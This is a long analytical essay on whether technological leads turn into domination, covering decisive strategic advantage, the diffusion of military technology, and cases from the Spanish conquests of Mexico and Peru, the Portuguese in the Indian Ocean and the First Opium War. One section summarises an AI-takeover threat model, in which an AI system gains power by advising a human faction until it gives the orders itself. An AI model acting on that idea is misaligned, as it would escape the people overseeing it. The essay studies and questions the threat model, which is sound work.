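# When a technological lead becomes domination: historical conquests, the atomic monopoly and the competition over AI

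## What is claimed for a technological lead

A technological lead is the gap between the best technology one side uses and the best its rival uses. It can be a gap in performance, as when one army's rifles reach three times as far as the other's, or in time, as when the rival would need five years to field the same weapon. According to a long-standing claim, a society, state or company with better technology can outwit or overpower its rivals, and those that fail to keep up end up conquered, dependent or poor. Historians have made this claim about guns and steamships, strategists about the atomic bomb, and more recently politicians and executives about artificial intelligence (AI). The political scientist Michael Horowitz opens *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Vladimir Putin's version from September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader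 in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

The claim runs together three ways of prevailing, and they need different evidence.

Overpowering a rival means beating it with better weapons. The evidence comes from battles, and a battle is useful evidence only if numbers, terrain, disease and local allies do not already explain the result. When the better-armed side wins alongside tens of thousands of local allies, the victory is weak evidence of what its weapons contributed.

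To outwit a rival is to know more than it does, plan better or deceive it. Showing that this happened requires knowing what each side believed at the time and what it would otherwise have done, which historians can seldom reconstruct in full. A side can also outwit a rival without a technological lead. Horowitz points out that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly. Anyone who credits a clever victory to technology therefore has to show that it came from the technology and not the staff work.

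To outgrow a rival is to build a much larger economy, and the evidence is decades of output statistics. The standard example comes from figures published by CNAS (2021), a security think tank in Washington. In 1790 Europe and India each held about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six and India less than two. CNAS also reports that Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land by 1914, a total that must include the independent American states European settlers had founded. These figures do not show whether economic decline led to conquest or resulted from it. The British East India Company took Bengal before factories gave Britain its industrial lead, so conquest may have caused part of India's decline. Outgrowing a rival is also slow. Industrialisation came in waves over decades, as *National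 Power After AI* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, and it was called a revolution because of the size of the change, not its speed.

### The steps from a lead to domination

Even a real technological lead gives its owner power over others only if it is large enough and lasts long enough to exploit. The owner must also convert the technical ability into wealth, military force or influence over the rival, and then use what it has gained.

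Suppose one of two bakeries on a street buys an oven that bakes in half the time. If the single clerk at the till is what limits sales, that bakery sells no more bread than before. Its lead is large, and may last for years if the other bakery cannot afford the same oven, but it has not been converted into sales.

How large a lead must be to outcompete the rest of the world depends on what the leader starts with. In an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, run by the AI researcher Katja Grace, one participant discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to do so (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller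 than the world's militaries. He was right about the 10,000-fold rise, since a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion, and world output was roughly 80 trillion at the time. A state that already produces a quarter of world output would match all the others combined if it tripled its production while theirs stayed the same.

How long a lead lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from the leader to others by purchase, copying, theft, training or independent invention. Diffusion can change a weapon's effect as well as shrink the leader's advantage. Horowitz observes that the machine gun helped the attacker while only one side had it, but once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

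Some of the best-equipped technological leaders have failed to convert their lead into military power. Ashley Tellis, a scholar of strategy whom Fair Observer quotes, defines national power as dominating the cycles of economic innovation and then using the fruits to produce effective military capabilities. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but failed at this second step. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had invested less in battleships, worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Horowitz uses the case to warn the United States about AI.

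A leader may also decline to use its advantage. In an essay on AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States did not strike Moscow with nuclear weapons in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Such restraint can come from risk aversion rather than moral scruple. Drawing on Bostrom's remarks about risk aversion, a participant in Grace's reading group thought that the United States would probably have refused a bet with even odds of global supremacy or destruction.

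A lead has to pass all four of these steps, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each step succeeded seven times in ten, independently of the rest, all four would succeed about one time in four. Someone can therefore believe that technology matters a great deal in war and trade and still doubt that a given lead will end in domination. The figures are only an illustration, and the steps are surely not independent, since a very large lead probably lasts longer and takes less skill to convert.

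### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the strongest form of the claim the name "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Winning a war or being the richest country on earth is not enough. The superiority need not be entirely technological, so money, territory, allies and surprise also count. Bostrom was concerned with a project that builds a machine far more intelligent than people, but his definition mentions no particular technology.

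A technological advantage is always relative to the opponents of the day. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. Several states today could destroy a large part of the world, but none of them can rule it. A newer wording of the entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because it perhaps requires that no existing or future attack could dislodge the holder.

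The definition is hard to apply to the past. Grace's readers could not agree on whether the Spanish had such an advantage in sixteenth-century America, or the United States in 1945. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that some technology could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that a particular state can get it in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the effort. He accepts that the first might be true but doubts the second, because states much stronger than their opponents have failed at much smaller goals. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have used Stone Age tools to drive off all attempts at contact.

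The island is a good illustration of the last step, use, but it is weak evidence of what a determined power could do. Mateusz grants that outsiders have little to gain there, and nobody has seriously tried to subdue it. The Sentinelese are protected by other people's moral reluctance to subdue them. Experts are also divided on AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) collects papers by experts who disagree even on whether a system of general human ability would alter the nuclear balance.

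### Copying the leader

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism, gave the classic reason to expect technological leads to be short. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states compete with no authority above them to protect the weak, so a state that ignores a rival's successful methods suffers for it. Competing states therefore come to imitate the military innovations of the most capable among them. This argument supports the belief that laggards get hurt, but it undermines the belief that leaders stay ahead, because fear of being hurt makes the others copy. It also assumes that a state survives its first encounters with a stronger enemy and has time to learn from them.

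Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, doubts that copying comes so readily. His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on money to buy or build the hardware and on organisational capital, the ability to change how a force recruits, trains and operates, and sometimes to demote the people who run it. A state may be able to afford the equipment but be unable to reorganise around it. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, a state needs enough of both to succeed rather than merely try. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

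A new way of fighting may require money, reorganisation or both. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, and even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, so the barrier to acquiring them has been mostly financial and has fallen as knowledge spread. Carrier warfare requires both, and most navies never took it up. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet Horowitz finds that al-Qaeda adopted it while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Those two were older organisations with successful methods of their own, so success with an old method can hinder the adoption of a new one. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, so far outclassed earlier ships that it devalued Britain's own large fleet, and Germany, with less old tonnage to abandon, gained on Britain after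 an initial period of inferiority.

Commerce speeds up copying. Horowitz notes that railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them, which made it hard for any army to keep an edge in rail transport, whereas few states can imitate stealth aircraft, which are purely military, expensive and very complex. Andrea and Mauro Gilli go further in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany could build a match for the *Dreadnought*, while China struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. They reject the common assumption in international relations that a follower enjoys an "advantage of backwardness" and can use the leader's research to catch up cheaply. The argument is a good corrective to Waltz for stealth fighters, but it may not carry over to technologies that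 companies sell to the public, and it describes China as it was in 2019.

States that cannot copy a rival's technology can respond in other ways. Some states that could not match American aircraft carriers gave up competing at sea, some allied themselves with the United States, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to sink the carriers.

Societies that fall behind a technological leader can meet a wide range of fates, some of them grim. A people may die out or lose most of its members, often more from disease than from weapons. A conqueror may take and govern its land. Its rulers may keep their thrones but sign away control of ports, tariffs or courts by treaty. A country may keep its full legal sovereignty yet depend on the leader for arms, machines or protection. Many states able to build nuclear weapons knowingly chose this course, accepting alliance obligations rather than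 paying money for protection. A country may also become poorer relative to the leader while growing richer than it was, or it may catch up. One country can go through several of these in turn, so the outcome depends on when one looks.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember conquests, but they rarely hear about a siege abroad that the invader abandoned, or a foreign border where a better-armed power made no headway for a century. The famous cases show that conquerors usually had better technology, but the claim depends on the converse, that those with better technology usually conquer. Testing it requires also counting the technological leads that did not end in conquest.

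The best-known use of such precedents in the debate about AI is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who studies advanced AI. It discusses three commanders who had great success with small forces. Kokotajlo warned at the outset that one set of historical cases "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". The warning is apt because he chose the three for their success.

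J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority between 1500 and the late eighteenth century, and that their expansion owed more to disease in the Americas and to deference towards strong Asian and African states. According to the Times Higher Education's review of the book, European states sent large professional armies against a non-European enemy only in North Africa and eastern Europe, where they lost to the Ottoman Empire more often than they won. The reviewer allows that the story of guns and empire does hold for 1800 to 1950, when industry gave Europeans a real technological advantage.

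The choice of end date can bias the verdict as much as the choice of battles. The historian Alan Mikhail, reviewing Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, stresses that Sharman carries his account to the present, after the empires have fallen, and so can write that "Europeans didn't win in the end". In a passage quoted in the Asian Review of Books, Sharman also describes many nineteenth-century empires as prestige projects that added little to their owners' strength. This is a fair reply to anyone who ends the account in 1914, but a late end date has its own bias. Independence in the 1950s or 1960s did not restore the lives or wealth already lost, and empires that fell after three generations had still dominated the people who lived under them.

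For this reason, the ten cases that follow, five from history and five from the present competition over AI, include some in which the claim fails. The Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru, but the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean faced states they could not simply overrun. China and Japan met the same industrial gap and fared very differently. New Zealand, Sudan and Ethiopia differed in their access to modern guns. The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was perhaps the starkest lead in a single weapon that any state has held, and it ended without American rule over the Soviet Union. In Iraq and Afghanistan, far poorer enemies outlasted forces with precision weapons, to differing degrees. Because the ten cases were picked for contrast, one cannot estimate from them how often leads end in domination, but they can show at which step a lead failed and what the weaker side did about it. The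 evidence on AI is thinner still, because one can measure the size of the lead and some of its uses, but not yet what will happen to the side that is behind.

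## Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean: three small Iberian expeditions, 1498 to 1572

Between 1519 and 1533 the Spaniards Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, in Mexico and Peru, though neither had landed with more than about 500 men. In the same decades the Portuguese, led by Afonso de Albuquerque, seized a string of ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo used these conquests as his three precedents and concluded that a small group with somewhat better technology, and somewhat more diplomatic and strategic cunning, can occasionally take over a society thousands of times its size.

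He was arguing against an opinion he had heard from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, that taking over the world first requires more power than the rest of the world combined. Cortés and Pizarro had a small fraction of the power of the empires they brought down, and their own side was divided. Cortés marched inland in defiance of his superiors, who sent an army to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought one another before they finished subduing Peru. The writer Kim MacQuarrie told Wiener, in *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, that conquistadors formed corporations before they set off to plunder, so these expeditions were closer to business ventures than to national wars.

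Kokotajlo concluded that cunning mattered by ruling out other explanations. Three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe in one generation seemed to him too many to explain by luck or personal genius. He thought better weapons helped but were not enough, since men in steel armour could still die and gunpowder was scarce. He imagined Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. Kokotajlo doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. Much of his argument depends on this thought experiment, which cannot be tested. In his view, the Spaniards and Portuguese also had practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century.

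He concluded that an AI system could seize power without miraculous weapons. It might only have to advise one human faction well enough for that faction to beat the others, and end up giving the orders itself.

He acknowledged that he was not a historian and had worked from Wikipedia, and he called the part about cunning a non-expert guess. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. He also denied having picked his cases to fit his argument. He said he had never heard of Albuquerque when he started, predicted that the same period would contain a third conqueror of this kind, and then found one. That successful prediction is some evidence for his argument, but his essay omits the Portuguese failure to take Aden in 1513 and their defeat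 in a naval battle against China in 1522.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and destroyed his ships so that nobody could turn back. The Aztec empire inland had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and, with over 200,000 inhabitants, was one of the largest cities in the world. On the march, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule, so his force grew even as he lost Spaniards. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took him hostage and ruled the city through him for some months.

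The arrangement ended in 1520. The Spanish governor whom Cortés had disobeyed sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left some 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, surprised the newcomers and enlisted the survivors. By the time he got back, Tenochtitlan was in revolt, and crowds trapped the Spaniards inside the palace. Moctezuma died there. Kokotajlo follows accounts that the Spaniards murdered him, while Spanish chroniclers blamed stones thrown by his own subjects. Cortés and his men fought their way out of the city by night with heavy losses.

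That flight is the best evidence of what Spanish weapons could do unaided. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, and there were more of them than at the landing, but they could not hold one hostile city.

After fleeing Tenochtitlan, Cortés and his men took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and organised a general revolt with the Tlaxcalans. But many city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, others tried to stay neutral, and a few joined Cortés and then left him. Smallpox, which had arrived with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, then spread through central Mexico and killed people on both sides.

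The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés then had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Even at the lowest estimate of allied numbers, Spaniards made up little more than one per cent of the army that took the city. The city fell that August. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled over them as well.

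### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Pizarro's target was larger. In *Conquest of the Incas*, Lakeman (2025) estimates that the Inca empire had eight to ten million people, from southern Colombia to northern Chile, and that the ethnic Incas who ruled it numbered only 100,000. Disease reached the empire before any Spanish army did. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond traces the epidemic to smallpox that spread overland from Spanish settlements in Panama and Colombia. Around 1526 it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and most of his court, and then his chosen heir. Two surviving sons went to war over the succession, and one, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro arrived with 168 men.

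Pizarro said that he came in peace, and Atahualpa agreed to see him. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* dates their meeting on the plaza of the town of Cajamarca to 16 November 1532. The Spaniards ambushed and seized the emperor there and massacred his guards. PBS's *Episode Two*, part of a television series based on Diamond's book, reports that 80,000 Inca troops were camped nearby and that more than 7,000 people died within a day.

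Sources disagree on the famous odds at Cajamarca. Time's *guns germs and steel by jared diamond* (2011) gives 476 to one, which is 80,000 Inca soldiers divided by 168 Spaniards. World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* gives 200 to one, which implies an army less than half as large. Whatever the true number, most of those soldiers withdrew without fighting. Kokotajlo supposes that the strange weapons frightened them and that they did not want to risk the emperor's life. The Spaniards defeated a royal escort in an enclosed square, and holding the emperor hostage neutralized the army.

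Pizarro held Atahualpa captive for eight months, obtained enough gold to fill a room to the ceiling, and then had him executed. With the help of some Inca generals, he occupied the capital, Cuzco, within about a year of Cajamarca and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca.

In 1536 Manco escaped and led a revolt. According to HistoryNet, the Spaniards in Cuzco sent 70 horsemen under Pizarro's brother Juan to break up the Inca force gathering in the Yucay Valley, and the riders found the valley floor covered with troops. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. They had begun to use captured horses and guns, and one of Kokotajlo's readers remarks that later Inca armies, though much smaller, did better in open battle once they were used to cavalry. But the Inca captured few weapons and horses, and they could not make steel blades or guns in quantity. Manco failed to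 retake Cuzco, his following dwindled, and he retreated. The Inca continued the war from their last capital, Vilcabamba, in the jungle of the Upper Amazon, until the Spanish took it in 1572.

The ambush at Cajamarca was over within a day, but the conquest it began took forty years. For most of that time the Spaniards ruled through Inca intermediaries, crushed rebellions or fought each other.

### Weapons, allies and smallpox

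Firearms mattered less than is popularly believed. Pizarro had only about a dozen guns, which were slow to load, and LitCharts' summary of Diamond's argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* ranks them far below steel swords, lances and horses. Southern Methodist University quotes Adam Herring, a specialist in pre-Columbian art there, who similarly says that the Inca were overconfident and did not understand what horses and metal weapons could do in a fight.

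Kokotajlo called the technological lead real but not overwhelming, and described the Aztecs and the Spanish as both medieval, feudal civilisations. One of his readers replied with a passage by a professional military historian who puts Native American armies thousands of years behind their counterparts in Europe, Asia and North Africa. The historian thinks a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army, fifteen centuries earlier, would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. As evidence he cites John Guilmartin's study of the overthrow of the Inca empire, which attributes much of the difference to old things such as pikes, horses and metal axes. If he is right, the lead was larger than Kokotajlo said, and cunning is less necessary to explain the result. Kokotajlo saw no great conflict between the two views, because he too considered technology the main factor.

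The historian is more persuasive about the weapons than about the outcome. A lead of that size explains how a few dozen horsemen could scatter thousands of men on foot, but not the Spanish retreat from Tenochtitlan in 1520 or the loss of four columns in Peru in 1536. Spaniards on unfavourable ground, or without enough allies, died in large numbers despite their steel weapons and horses.

Historians of the conquest have lately begun to ask how the coalition that beat an empire came together, rather than how a handful of Spaniards beat it. The Mexican evidence supports this approach. Cortés lost Tenochtitlan in 1520 and took it in 1521, and the most obvious change was an allied army of at least 80,000. He had also acquired boats, more cannon and more Spaniards, and smallpox had struck the defenders. The allies had their own reasons for joining him. Kokotajlo imagines that they saw the newcomers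 as representatives of a powerful faraway state with useful weapons, and as a chance to gain the upper hand over Tenochtitlan.

In Peru the Spaniards could capture the imperial structure itself, so they did not have to defeat ten million people one district at a time. By Lakeman's figures there were eighty to a hundred subjects for each ethnic Inca, and the Incas had conquered the forebears of many of them. Such subjects have less reason to die for the dynasty, and officials who are used to obeying one man at the top may go on obeying him when a foreigner holds him prisoner. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that the Incas and Aztecs, who were used to winning open battles, made the mistake of reacting as empires when they should have reacted as a rebellious province. Manco and his successors did eventually fight that way, and lasted 36 years.

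Alliances do not explain why the Spaniards, rather than their far more numerous allies, ended up in charge. Kokotajlo asked why, since the Spaniards were divided too, no ambitious local ruler allied with one set of conquistadors against another and came out on top. He thought cunning was part of the answer but that other factors explained most of it. Geography must be one of them, because ships could bring more Spaniards to Mexico and nobody in Mexico could attack Spain. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all benefited from claiming that a great power would soon send reinforcements, although the men on their way to Cortés had orders to arrest him.

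The other possible explanation is disease, and Kokotajlo met most resistance on this point. Matthew Barnett, who was then summarising AI research for a newsletter, argued that Old World diseases were the main cause of the American conquests and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. Barnett cites death rates of about 40 per cent for the Aztecs, 60 to 90 per cent for the Inca within a few years of smallpox arriving, and 90 or 95 per cent for the whole New World from all the imported diseases over a much longer time. Kokotajlo remembered something closer to half for the early epidemics. Barnett took several of his numbers from Wikipedia, and every such estimate depends on a guess about how many people lived there before. The loss was enormous by any of these estimates, but they don't show how much of it had happened by the day of a given battle.

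Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, the lesson would be that a small force can take over a region 1,000 times its size rather than 10,000 times, which is still astonishing. Barnett answered that a society which has lost nine people in ten hardly exists as a society. Its chain of command is in ruins, the survivors are sick or nursing the sick, nobody tends the crops, and people who don't know what causes the disease look for someone to blame. Another reader traced the disagreement to how much power a society loses when 90 per cent of its people die. Kokotajlo was assuming roughly 90 per cent, while Barnett's position implied perhaps 99.9 per cent.

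The timing of the epidemics is mixed evidence for disease as an explanation of the conquests. Kokotajlo points out in his replies on the EA Forum that smallpox spread in Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and lost the city. It therefore cannot explain how he got into the palace. It may well have helped him take the city a year later, though it killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru the epidemic came before Pizarro and set off the civil war he found there. Kokotajlo rightly notes that civil wars are common without epidemics, but a disease that kills the emperor, the heir and most of the court in quick succession is unusually likely to start one. He also predicted that nobody would find small bands of outsiders taking over European kingdoms after the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of people. He had not checked this, and the comparison is loose anyway,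 because plague also struck Europe's neighbours, whereas many Spaniards had immunity to smallpox from childhood.

Disease probably mattered most after the fighting. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether it had let the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region once Tenochtitlan had fallen. Betraying the Tlaxcalans would have been dangerous if disease had not shrunk their army. But the Indigenous population kept falling for generations, while more Spaniards kept arriving.

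The remaining question is how far the Spaniards outwitted the two rulers. Moctezuma and Atahualpa each let armed strangers come close enough to capture him, apparently believing that he could manage them afterwards. Neither ruler believed this because he took the Spaniards for gods. Kokotajlo reports that the Inca soon decided they were men, and that most Aztecs never took the idea seriously. Atahualpa's misjudgement looks reasonable given what he knew, since he had a victorious army and the visitors numbered 168. Pizarro knew that seizing the ruler had worked in Mexico a dozen years earlier, which Atahualpa had no way of learning. Cortés had no such precedent and knew almost nothing about the empire he was marching into, so his success owed more to improvising than to information. Spaniards wrote most of the surviving accounts, and men reporting to a king about an unauthorised war had good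 reason to describe accidents as plans.

### The Portuguese at sea and ashore

Vasco da Gama reached Calicut, on the south-west coast of India, in 1498, after a voyage three times as long as Columbus's, according to Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016). Gelber, in a review of Roger Crowley's history of these conquests, writes that the first person the Portuguese met on the quay was a Tunisian merchant who had come overland and who swore at them in Castilian. The Portuguese had reached people who already traded with Europe, knew its weapons and had been through its epidemics.

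The Portuguese had the advantage of ships that could carry heavy guns. In 1500 their king ordered the commander Pedro Álvares Cabral to keep his distance from hostile ships and force them to surrender by gunfire alone. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) describes a battle off the Malabar coast in 1502 that showed the value of this tactic. Eighteen Portuguese vessels met some 20 large and 70 small Indian ships, sailed through them in line firing broadsides at the waterline, then turned and did it again. The Indian ships had many guns, but all were small and did no structural damage. Some Asian merchant ships had hulls built without iron nails, so heavy shot damaged them badly. Few Asian states apart from China kept a navy, and the Portuguese were often fighting merchants who had to defend themselves.

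On land the gap was much smaller. In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker stress that Portuguese in India repeatedly told people at home that Asia was not America. Their enemies there had firearms and steel swords, and 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal empire as Pizarro's had destroyed the Inca. Chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese held Cochin in 1504 against 80,000 men from Calicut, but *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) puts the attackers at 5,000 at most. Around 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army faced them with superior weapons, and rivers and swamps forced the attackers into narrow crossings under the defenders' guns. Since chroniclers inflated this army sixteenfold, the figures for Mexico and Peru should be treated with some suspicion too.

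The Portuguese could lose even at sea. At Chaul in 1508, a well-armed fleet of Egyptian Mamluks, Gujaratis and Muslim sailors from Kerala, with good artillery, defeated and killed the viceroy's son. The viceroy defeated the Mamluks at sea near Diu the following year. De Jesus credits his broadside guns, while Subrahmanyam and Parker put more weight on the Gujaratis from Diu, who deserted their Mamluk allies and left them exposed.

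Albuquerque, who governed the Portuguese possessions from 1509 to 1515, used this advantage to seize territory. He took Goa in 1510. In 1511 he led 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies against Malacca, a trading city of more than 100,000 people on the strait that linked India with China. His ships' guns, 400 of them by one account, failed to break the city, so his men stormed the stockade. Within a month they had built a timber fort, which they soon replaced with one made of stone from demolished houses and mosques. He failed at Aden in 1513, where naval gunnery could not decide the fight and the chain of command broke down. In 1515 he took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Kokotajlo dates the completion of the plan to 1513, which is too early for Hormuz and leaves out Aden. The conquests are still remarkable for a force that seldom exceeded a thousand or so Portuguese.

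Albuquerque's methods then spread to his enemies. As early as 1513 he complained that opponents in western India had remade their artillery, arms and fortresses on the Portuguese pattern, and told the king that gunsmiths in Goa made better iron firearms than German gunsmiths did. Renegades and smugglers helped spread the weapons and skills. Perhaps 5,000 European Christians were working for local rulers by 1600, and in 1546 a Portuguese official counted over 130 cannon bearing Portugal's coat of arms in the states around Cochin. The sultans of Aceh, on Sumatra, got gunners and up-to-date weapons from the Ottomans. The Chinese captured Portuguese guns, copied them, and used the copies when they defeated Martim Afonso de Melo's fleet in 1522.

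The clear Portuguese lead on land thus lasted perhaps a decade or two, and De Jesus finds that it had almost disappeared against Gujarat by the 1540s. In 1547 the governor João de Castro landed near Broach with about 1,800 men. The sultan had 5,000, with cavalry, field guns and elephants. When the Gujaratis fell back, Castro realised they were trying to draw him away from his boats and returned to the shore. The sultan would not attack him there, within reach of the river, so there was no battle. The next year a Portuguese official wrote home that the whole world was full of firearms.

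The fort held up better. Subrahmanyam and Parker call the European artillery fortress the one universal asset, because it let a small garrison hold what a fleet had seized. Albuquerque's castle at Malacca was still part of the city's defences 130 years later.

### Why Asian rulers let them stay

In *Empires of the Weak*, J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans won supremacy at sea by default, because the land-based states of Asia were largely indifferent to trade and war on the water. His article *Myths of military revolution* (2018) credits European success partly to local allies, but more to the Europeans' deference to strong states. It disputes the thesis that gunpowder warfare forced European states to build huge drilled armies and the bureaucracies to pay for them, and that these then conquered the world. Sharman objects that the expeditions sent overseas had none of those features. Over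 the same centuries the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building large land empires, and according to StrategyPage's review, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, Europeans did the same only in the Americas.

De Jesus calls this picture of indifference too simple, because sixteenth-century sultans welcomed merchants and looked after them, and because some opponents fought the Portuguese at sea for decades. The Muslim traders of Kerala fought them with small sailing and rowing boats in the 1520s and 1530s, and kept trading with the Maldives, Gujarat and the Red Sea despite every Portuguese attempt to stop them. Control of the sea also gave the Portuguese some leverage over land powers. The Sultanate of Bijapur needed sulphur and war horses from the Persian Gulf for its wars with its neighbours. The Portuguese controlled the supply, and Castro used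 that as leverage in peace negotiations in the 1540s. They also sold passes to merchant ships and seized those that sailed without one. The Portuguese therefore influenced trade and occasionally policy, but they never ruled Bijapur, Gujarat or the Mughals, and they lost their settlement at Hughli when the Mughals besieged it in 1632.

Sharman's account considerably weakens Kokotajlo's third precedent. Kokotajlo's claim was about small groups taking over large societies, and Albuquerque did not take over the large societies around the Indian Ocean. If their rulers did not much care who held Goa or Hormuz, his small force never faced their full strength. Kokotajlo can still fairly ask what difference it makes that Albuquerque conquered ports and not civilisations, since he achieved what he set out to do. Malacca, at least, was a state in its own right, with far more people than the attackers.

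The third case also matters to the dispute about disease. Kokotajlo first answered Barnett by pointing out that Albuquerque succeeded without any epidemic. Barnett noted that this expedition, the only one without help from disease, was also the only one that won ports rather than an empire. This does not prove that smallpox made the difference, since the Portuguese also had a much smaller lead in weapons and much more modest aims than the Spanish. But Albuquerque's career cannot show that Cortés and Pizarro would have won without smallpox.

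In Mexico and Peru the survivors of the conquests lived under Spanish rule for about three hundred years, while in Asia the Portuguese taxed and harassed merchants but ruled the people of only a few towns. European armies did not fight the Mughals until the eighteenth century, or defeat China until after 1839. By then the Portuguese had lost much of their network. The Dutch took Malacca in 1641, and in 1698 an army from Oman captured the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa, in East Africa, after a siege of nearly three years. Goa remained Portuguese until Indian troops took it in 1961.

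## China and Japan after 1839: two answers to the same gap

For three centuries after the Portuguese arrived, Europeans traded in China and Japan on terms that Asian rulers set. Britain overturned those terms in China in the war of 1839–1842, and the United States did the same in Japan in 1854 without a battle. Neither China nor Japan had ships to match the foreign fleets. By 1905 Japan had beaten Russia, while China owed reparations to every major power.

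### The war of 1839 to 1842

The First Opium War began after a Chinese commissioner, Lin Zexu, seized the opium that British merchants were selling illegally in the southern port of Canton. Britain wanted payment for the drug, more open ports and an end to the rules that confined its trade to Canton. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, an online history project, the fleet that reached Canton in June 1840 had 16 warships with 540 guns, four armed steamers and some 4,000 fighting men. Reinforcements later raised the force to about 12,000, against an empire of roughly 400 million people.

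The British could win at sea without steam. In November 1839, before the British fleet arrived, two sailing frigates with 46 guns between them fought 29 Chinese war junks and fire-boats near Canton. The frigates blew up one junk, sank or badly damaged several more, and had one sailor wounded.

Steam let the British take that firepower up rivers. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer owned by the East India Company, needed only six feet of water when fully loaded. It could move against wind and tide, chase junks into the shallows and tow the big sailing warships within range of a fort. In its first battle, on 7 January 1841, it landed about 600 Indian soldiers and blew up a junk with a rocket. The British took two forts in an hour. They had 38 men wounded and killed an estimated 500 or more.

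On land, most Chinese soldiers with firearms carried matchlocks, fired by a smouldering cord, and many others had only spears, swords or bows. The guns in the forts were mostly on fixed mounts, so their crews could hardly aim at a moving ship. British infantry had flintlock muskets, light field guns and long practice at firing in volleys. Bad weather could cancel much of the British advantage. On 30 May 1841, at Sanyuanli outside Canton, a militia of villagers with hoes, spears and a few matchlocks surrounded a detachment of Indian soldiers in the British force during a rainstorm. The soldiers' flintlocks misfired in the wet. One soldier died and 15 were wounded before marines arrived with newer muskets that worked in the rain.

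A report to the British government in 1847 put British combat losses for the whole war at 69 killed and 451 wounded, and guessed that 18,000 to 20,000 Chinese were killed or wounded. The British figure leaves out disease, which killed 448 men in hospital in less than six months of 1840, and it may be too low even for combat. The National Army Museum counts 34 British dead in the last major battle alone, at Chinkiang in July 1842. A naval surgeon who was there heard an estimate of 200, though he also wrote that he had never known so many deaths from sunstroke in one day.

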